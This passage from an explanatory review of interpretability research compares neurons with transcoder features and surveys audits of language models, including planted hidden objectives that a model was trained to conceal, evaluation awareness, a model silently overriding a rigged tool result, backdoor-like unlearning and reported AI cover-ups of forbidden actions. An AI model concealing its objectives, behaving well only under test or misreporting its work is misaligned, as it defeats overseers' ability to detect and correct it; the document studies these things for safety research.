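These interventions are good evidence that some neurons carry recognizable steps. The researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, so the results provide little evidence about the other 234 in the circuit.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found further support by comparing the features of 13 open transcoders with the neurons of the models that the transcoders imitate. Many features were near copies of single neurons, with almost the same input direction and output vector. These copies were rare in early layers, but in the late layers of the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters, they made up 37% of the features and 83% of all feature activity.

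The copies of neurons were also the most reproducible part of a transcoder. Two transcoders with a million features each, trained on the same layer, shared only about 22,000 features, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons. The layer has 20,480 neuron poles, so learning a million features produced about as many reproducible units as the layer already had.

Keeping only the most active neurons also preserved the model's predictions better than a transcoder did, once the researchers had trained a small correction to the layer's output. This comparison somewhat favours neurons, because the researchers trained the correction partly on the model's final predictions, while standard transcoders learn only to reproduce one layer's output.

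Transcoders did better than neurons on narrow concepts. In a test of 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature was active on the phrase in 76% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never was. A model translating the Russian word for "red" used three neurons that each had several meanings, but transcoder features that combined two to four neurons isolated the colour. So some concepts seem to be spread over small groups of neurons, at least in the layer examined.

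### The claim that networks are already clean

Cammarata's essay of October 2026 went further than these studies and drew much more attention. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and was an author of *Zoom In*, argues that the field misread its founding examples. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

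The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before a rater ignores it. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, but at lower activations it also responds to other voyages and to steam engines. A rater could count this as one job or three, depending on how strict they are. Cammarata acknowledges this and says the number is only a rough guide. He argues that lowering the threshold mostly adds related meanings, and that what matters is whether the mixture is arbitrary. In the smaller sets he examined closely, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when strongly active.

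Even on these figures, the remainder is large. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles, so 2% to 4% is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. Mechanisms an auditor cares about could be in that remainder.

Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends what it detects step by step during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think they were unrelated.

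Cammarata also reinterprets the early vision examples. *Zoom In* described a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 as a case of superposition because a car detector seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah thought this was how the network stored the car for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car from that combination, and that he never saw another example. He now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

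Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost nothing they could interpret in the model's last layer. He trained versions of the same size on the same data, with later improvements to the architecture, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things. This is a good reason to doubt that a network short of space must develop polysemantic neurons, but it is weaker evidence about language models, which have far more to represent.

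The original InceptionV1 may also contain features that no single neuron represents. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse dictionaries to find curve detectors at angles for which nobody had found a neuron, and to split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. A list of single neurons will omit any curve detector that exists only as a combination of neurons.

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where many components share a limited space, but not among the neurons, because superposition in both places would create too much noise. As further evidence, Linsefors cites adversarial parameter decomposition, which found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons. That count may be too low, since the method can fail to separate mechanisms that are rarely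 active in its training text.

### Descriptions written by agents

Goodfire followed the essay in November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) first zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each run, which raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%.

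That 2.9% rise may matter more than it sounds. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the same increase would take the loss from 2.71 to 2.79. A slightly higher loss, 2.84, corresponded to a model trained with about a quarter of the computing power. The two models are very different, so the comparison is only a reason not to assume that a rise of a few per cent is negligible.

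Tigges and colleagues then asked what each neuron does when it is strongly active. For each such activation, they traced a subcircuit, made up of the earlier neurons that caused it and the later neurons that used the result. They grouped each neuron's subcircuits into modes. Two activations belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in the computation, even when the texts differ. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Some had more. One neuron mostly related to Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes.

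A neuron's modes are a better basis for describing it than a list of texts. *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses several cooperating agents to describe polysemantic neurons, argues that forcing one description on a neuron produces vague generalizations. But an auditor may care most about a rare mode, which has little effect on the neuron's average importance.

AI agents ran experiments on each neuron to write its description. The researchers then tested whether another model could use the description to predict the neuron's activity.

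| Test | Result | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the neuron will be active in a passage | 95% accuracy | Random text |
| Predict its activation at each token, and use the predictions in place of the ablated neuron | 73% of the restorable damage repaired | The most that such a replacement could repair |
| Write text that activates it | Stronger activation than any observed | A collection of 10 billion tokens |

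These tests are much more demanding than asking whether a description sounds right, but the first is easier to pass than it looks. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 10,000, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the passages where it is strongly active and 5% of those where it is not. Among 10,000 ordinary passages, the judge would wrongly flag about 500 and probably also flag the one in which the neuron is strongly active. A description can therefore separate typical examples from random text and still be far too broad to predict when the neuron will be active.

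The 73% is a share of the damage that a perfect prediction could repair in this set-up, not of the total damage. For example, if ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and a perfect prediction could restore 0.008, the description would restore about 0.0058, or 58% of the total. The result applies to strong activations, which also mattered most to the model's performance.

Perhaps the most useful result for safety is that newly written text can activate a neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text. This shows that some descriptions of neurons hold beyond the examples they were based on. An auditor could use the same approach to explore what a neuron does on inputs that ordinary samples never contain.

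Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar difference between strong and weak activations. When they used only each unit's strongest activations, a neuron's examples were about as easy to recognize as a transcoder feature's. When they sampled from the full range, the neuron's examples were noticeably harder to recognize than the feature's. So the evidence that people and agents can describe neurons is good for strong activations but much weaker for the rest.

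### What neurons write

Most descriptions of a neuron concern the inputs that activate it. In their study for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap instead interpreted the neuron's output vector, using the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the model's internal state that makes the model ready to express that token. Researchers can then see which tokens a neuron's output vector makes the model more ready to express.

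One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes "John" to the output on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the Gospel of John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by the inputs that activate it. An existing automatic description, based on when the neuron is active, doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This addresses a narrower question than Cammarata's because it covers only what a neuron writes at a given moment. A neuron that is active in many unrelated situations can still count as contributing a single concept if it writes one recognizable thing. The finding also doesn't show that anyone could predict the situations in which such a neuron is active.

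They tested the other two objections by intervening on neurons. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which makes it easier to connect neurons in different layers. When they switched neurons off to test facts, they usually had to change many neurons before the model answered wrongly. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

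The old observation that facts are spread across many neurons was right, but the individual neurons can be interpreted. Explaining one fact may still require a long list of neurons, many of which also serve other facts. The "John" neuron shows why, since it helps supply a name but can't determine which John a question is about.

### More neurons as models grow

A whole-model account has to cover all the neurons that matter at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons matter in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each token, the study kept the most strongly active neurons, set the rest to zero, and looked for the smallest number of neurons it could keep while holding the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire paper.

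In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons needed still rose, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
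| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At one second per description, reading about the neurons behind a single token in the largest Gemma model would take more than three days without a break.

These numbers are compatible with Transluce's circuit of 200 neurons. That circuit had to preserve only the choice between two verb forms, and the other neurons stayed at their average values. In this study, the model has to predict whatever comes next, with the other neurons set to zero. The study also ranks neurons by activation, and ranking them by their effect on the output might reduce the number needed.

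The Goodfire figure of 7.8% of neurons kept leaves out a shared expert that is always on. Including that expert's neurons raises the share kept to about 18%, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not checked whether this is also true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

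This shows that a complete explanation of one prediction gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it is easy to describe. It does not show that single neurons are hard to describe, despite the title of the post.

### From descriptions to predictions

The connections between neurons are probably hard to read from the weights, which makes long lists more of a problem. Neurons are subject to the same accidental connections as transcoder features. Llama 3.1 8B has about 100 billion pairs of neurons, all connected through a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), which studies a one-layer model, explains that such connections can make a computation hard to interpret even when every unit is understood. The same problem would arise if Linsefors is right that the neurons are clean and the residual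 stream is crowded.

Several researchers mentioned in the news report on Cammarata's essay doubted how much follows from it. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because Cammarata's is the share of neurons with a recognizable job, while Hilton's is the share of the computation that anyone can explain.

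testingthewaters proposed a simple standard for the Goodfire results: an explanation should tell a researcher more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would. A neuron labelled "Texas" that is active on a prompt about Dallas adds little by this standard. A harder test would be a prompt with a randomly generated pattern that the model has to learn on the spot, where descriptions based on familiar text might not help.

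The evidence so far supports descriptions of most neurons when they are strongly active, and circuits for particular prompts and tasks, but not predictions of the whole model. A direct test would replace the activations of all the neurons at once with values predicted from their descriptions, and measure how well the model still worked. In their simulations, Tigges and colleagues ablate a given neuron and measure how much of the damage its description can repair, while the rest of the model computes as usual. If every neuron were replaced, each prediction would depend on earlier predictions that were already partly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders give some idea of how hard this would be. They pass on exact numbers instead of guesses based on a sentence of English, but replacing every MLP layer with them still changed the most likely next token on half of the test prompts.

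## Audits for planted behaviours and the decisions of AI laboratories

An auditor wouldn't need an account of the whole model if existing tools could reliably find the few mechanisms that matter for safety. The closest available test of whether they can is a blind audit, in which one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is. The first team knows the answer, so it can score the second team's findings.

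### The hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known blind audit at Anthropic and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers. The researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, including by exploiting their errors.

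The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also acted on biases left out of this second stage, so it had apparently learned a general objective as well as the 47 specific behaviours.

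Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

The three successful teams had the training data as well as access to the model's internals, so this result doesn't show that access to the internals made the difference. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), interpretability tools helped auditors win this game by leading them from the model's odd behaviour to the data behind it. In later work by Bricken and colleagues, AI agents acting as auditors succeeded with a sparse dictionary trained on the model's own data but failed with one trained on text that didn't include the documents about the study. The dictionary may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for documents that revealed the planted behaviour.

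The teams had found an objective and its source, but not a circuit. Lindsey and colleagues came closer to the mechanism, although they already knew the model's hidden objective. They located features for reward-model bias in the same model, and these were often active on the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

### Turning activity into text

An auditor of a real model may have no incriminating documents to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool designed to read what a model represents directly from its internal activity.

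A natural language autoencoder (NLA) starts from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives the model's internal activity at one token, inserted into its prompt in place of a word, and writes a short description of it. The second copy reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original activity. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers report as

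$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

FVE is the fraction of variance explained, where *h* is the original activity, *ĥ* is the reconstruction, and *h̄* is the average activity over a body of text. A pair that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

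A description can score well without being true or even readable. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the score rose. To prevent this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text, and first trained both copies on the resulting summaries. The descriptions therefore start out as plausible guesses, and only the later training ties them to the activity.

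The descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean history, one description included a historical source that the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. However, the researchers could check only claims about the text. An auditor mostly wants to know about the model's reasoning, and there are no known correct answers to check those claims against. Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, reports in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* that the outputs were usually guesses about the surrounding text rather than good descriptions of the activity.

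One experiment gives better evidence that the descriptions can capture something the model uses. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted both versions back into internal activity, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked simply by making a word more likely. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

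### An automated audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then repeated the hidden-objective audit with an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the auditor. The agent didn't know about the original study. It could talk to the target model and, depending on the test, use an NLA, a sparse dictionary or a search of the training data. It succeeded if its report showed that the target knew its odd behaviours exploited documented biases in reward models.

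Without access to the training data, agents won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. The sparse dictionary revealed features for single biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. In a typical win, the agent got the target to show one of its odd behaviours, then found descriptions of it as a known reward-model bias.

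The NLA added nothing when agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the documents about the invented study. An ordinary text search found those documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the problem had arisen in the second stage and mostly searched there.

The advantage over the baseline is large, but the setting favoured the NLA in three ways. First, the researchers trained it on the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already located the reward-model features. When they trained an NLA on a later layer, its output mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Second, the NLA began as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained the secret. The researchers think training may have drawn out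 this knowledge, so it is hard to tell how much of the NLA's output came from the target's activity and how much from its own weights. Third, they changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. The old rules undervalued such evidence, but the change makes the results hard to compare with earlier ones.

Repeating the audit would have limited benefit. If runs were independent and each had a 12% to 15% chance of succeeding, 19 to 24 runs would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Someone would still have to recognize the correct report among the wrong ones. The runs also share an NLA, so if it reads the wrong layer, they could all miss the same thing.

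The winning agents named the objective, but even they did not find a circuit, meaning the components that lead from the objective to chocolate in a recipe. An NLA can't identify these components because it doesn't show which part of the activity produced a description.

### Audits before a release

Anthropic also used NLAs on models that nobody had deliberately misaligned. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect that the training data contained prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. They inspected the data and found such examples, which confirmed the cause.

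In another case, the model had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, so the researchers built an attribution graph. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and later outweighed the feature for the tool's result. Of the cases here, this comes closest to finding a circuit, though the mechanism came from the graph rather than the NLA's descriptions.

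Anthropic also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes tests may behave well only during them. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the model as aware if the NLA's description of any of them referred to a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware in 16% of tests of destructive behaviour while coding, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and less than 1% in ordinary conversations. Measured awareness generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic.

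These comparisons are good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but it can also miss awareness that the model states in writing. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected any suspicion, mainly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. But the NLA's descriptions didn't mention a test even at tokens right next to the written suspicion.

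### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has versions of a model from before and after further training can look for what changed. Anthropic compares this to the "diff" tools that let programmers review only the altered lines of a program. Researchers at OpenAI have used the approach to study models that became broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples. They first selected the dictionary features whose activity differed most between the two models (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*). This step could miss a feature that had a large causal effect but whose activity had barely changed.

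Auditors can study neurons without a dictionary. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the base model. It tested models with planted backdoors, models with broad misalignment, and models that had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated outputs. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours from the weights. In a separate test, single neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

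Identifying the neurons behind a behaviour comes closer to explaining its mechanism than describing the objective does, because those neurons are components of the behaviour's circuit. A full account of the circuit would also need the connections between the neurons and a test for backup components. Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had. An auditor can therefore often understand a changed neuron from its earlier function, but the neuron may also serve ordinary functions that the auditor would not want to disable.

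They also examined models trained by "unlearning", which is meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the mechanism behind the more general methods resembled a backdoor. Presumably nobody intended to build this mechanism, which makes the finding more relevant to real audits than findings about planted behaviours, although the researchers did know which subject to investigate.

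A comparison also requires an earlier version of the model without the behaviour. If a dangerous mechanism developed gradually during the original training, there may be no such version.

### Agents that test explanations

Audits take a lot of skilled work, so researchers are handing more of it to AI agents. The system in *Automated Interpretability And Feature Discovery In Language Models With Agents* (2026) runs two loops. In one, an agent proposes competing explanations of a feature, writes prompts that should tell them apart, and revises the explanations after seeing the results. In the other, it writes sets of prompts and looks for features that distinguish one set from another. On Google's Gemma 2 models and on neurons in weight-sparse transformers, the explanations were better than those a model writes in a single attempt, and the search found some features relevant to safety.

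This kind of testing is valuable because it can show that an explanation is wrong. It produces better descriptions of components, but someone still has to work out how the components combine. An auditor's assumptions can also limit a search. The agents in the NLA study missed documents in their own data because they had already decided where misalignment comes from.

### What a failed search would mean

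Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Narrow finetuning often leaves a constant trace in a model's activity, which can reveal the subject of the training even on the first few tokens of random web text. The hidden objective also had a single cause and a written description, and a real problem may lack both. The planted case may be harder in one respect, because the researchers trained the model to conceal its motive.

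Auditors in these games also know that there is something to find. A benchmark whose only model has a planted behaviour can't measure how often they would wrongly report one in an unaltered model, so future audits should include unaltered models. Auditors' success in finding one behaviour is also weak evidence that they have found the rest, since an agent could win the game without listing most of the 47 trained biases. The NLA helped agents connect an odd behaviour to its cause, but didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

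The success rates also show how little a clean audit proves. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that an audit finds such an objective 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance becomes

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.85}{0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90} \approx 0.086$$

The risk has fallen only from 10% to 8.6%. An audit that found 90% of hidden objectives would lower it to about 1.1%, but nobody can measure an audit's detection rate on natural objectives without already knowing which models have them.

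Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, made the general argument in a 2025 post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. His central point is that interpretability may demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). Nanda doubts that any current line of research will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. He still considers interpretability worth funding as one safeguard among several, because it could help with the systems that come before superintelligence.

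The evidence from audits supports him. Researchers could check each positive finding in the training data, in a graph or by changing the model, but they had nothing comparable to check when a tool found nothing.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing a problem that matters for safety, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first.

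The main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers derived a direction for evaluation awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%. They had no detailed account of the mechanism, and sparse dictionaries did no better than this simple method.

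The DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on sparse dictionaries and had reduced their error, but couldn't tell how much the reduction mattered. It had also predicted that detectors built from dictionary features would generalise better to unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. The team still found dictionaries useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

Complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach to the team, because dictionaries leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing, representations may be spread over many layers, and self-repair obscures the results of ablation. Models now act over many steps and use tools, so the computation behind a behaviour is much longer than for a single prediction. Some researchers hope to train networks that are easier to read, but the team saw no sign that this would become cheap enough for leading models.

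The team calls the ambitious programme one bet among several, and doesn't claim that it is impossible or should stop. But the team argues that an additional researcher would probably achieve more elsewhere, especially if very powerful AI is only two to five years away. The decision therefore depends on timing as well as on the evidence about circuits.

The team also wants ambitious work to show results on practical tasks. This is a sensible guard against self-deception, since a lower error or a tidier graph may mean little. But success on most such tasks depends on finding one useful thing. A method that explained twice as much of a model might do no better on any of them, though it would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted a complete list of critical circuits.

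### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalize.

One reason is that monitoring a model's written reasoning may be becoming less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have caused incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led to these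 incidents and can't wait for a complete theory.

Lindsey also says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, although they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Both teams had invested heavily in the ambitious approach and had access to leading models, so their decisions show that people well placed to judge don't expect a full account soon enough to rely on it. The decisions are weaker evidence about whether a full account is possible, because a laboratory with urgent problems might make the same choice even if one were ten years away.

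### The case for continuing

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, replied to the DeepMind team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the programmer may never notice a wrong assumption. Full understanding would be more like using a proper debugger, and would be more likely to carry over to future models, because someone who knows why a safeguard works can better predict when it will stop working. Gao argues that the field can measure progress by whether circuits become simpler and more faithful.

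The first argument fits the audits, where descriptions of a model's activity needed other evidence to confirm them. The measure of progress is less convincing by itself, because researchers can keep improving circuits for chosen tasks without covering more of the model.

Goodfire has also continued to work on whole models. Its 2026 studies describe a model in terms of its own neurons or weights, which avoids the dictionary error that the DeepMind team objected to. Parameter decomposition, however, has an error of its own. Neither approach resolves the objection about long, many-step behaviour, because the evidence comes mostly from single predictions.

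Other critics object to how the pragmatic approach measures success. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that internal methods must compete with simpler methods that have less overhead, so work survives if it scores well, whether or not it adds to understanding. It considers NLAs a failure on two counts, because nobody can trace what produced a description and the description may be invented. The criticism of their mechanism is fair, but an NLA did help find faulty training data in a real model. Some readers of the DeepMind post objected more broadly that important discoveries often come from curiosity and would not have passed a test of usefulness within ten years.

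*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the Alignment Research Center's plan to track the structure that a model acquires during training and use it to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically. The estimate would come from the learned algorithm itself and wouldn't require an example of the failure, so it would help with triggers too rare to appear in any practical sample. Winer calls the plan "hoped-for", and several of its ingredients don't exist yet. The plan would produce a probability instead of a list of circuits, which might be enough to decide whether to release a model but wouldn't show which mechanism to repair.
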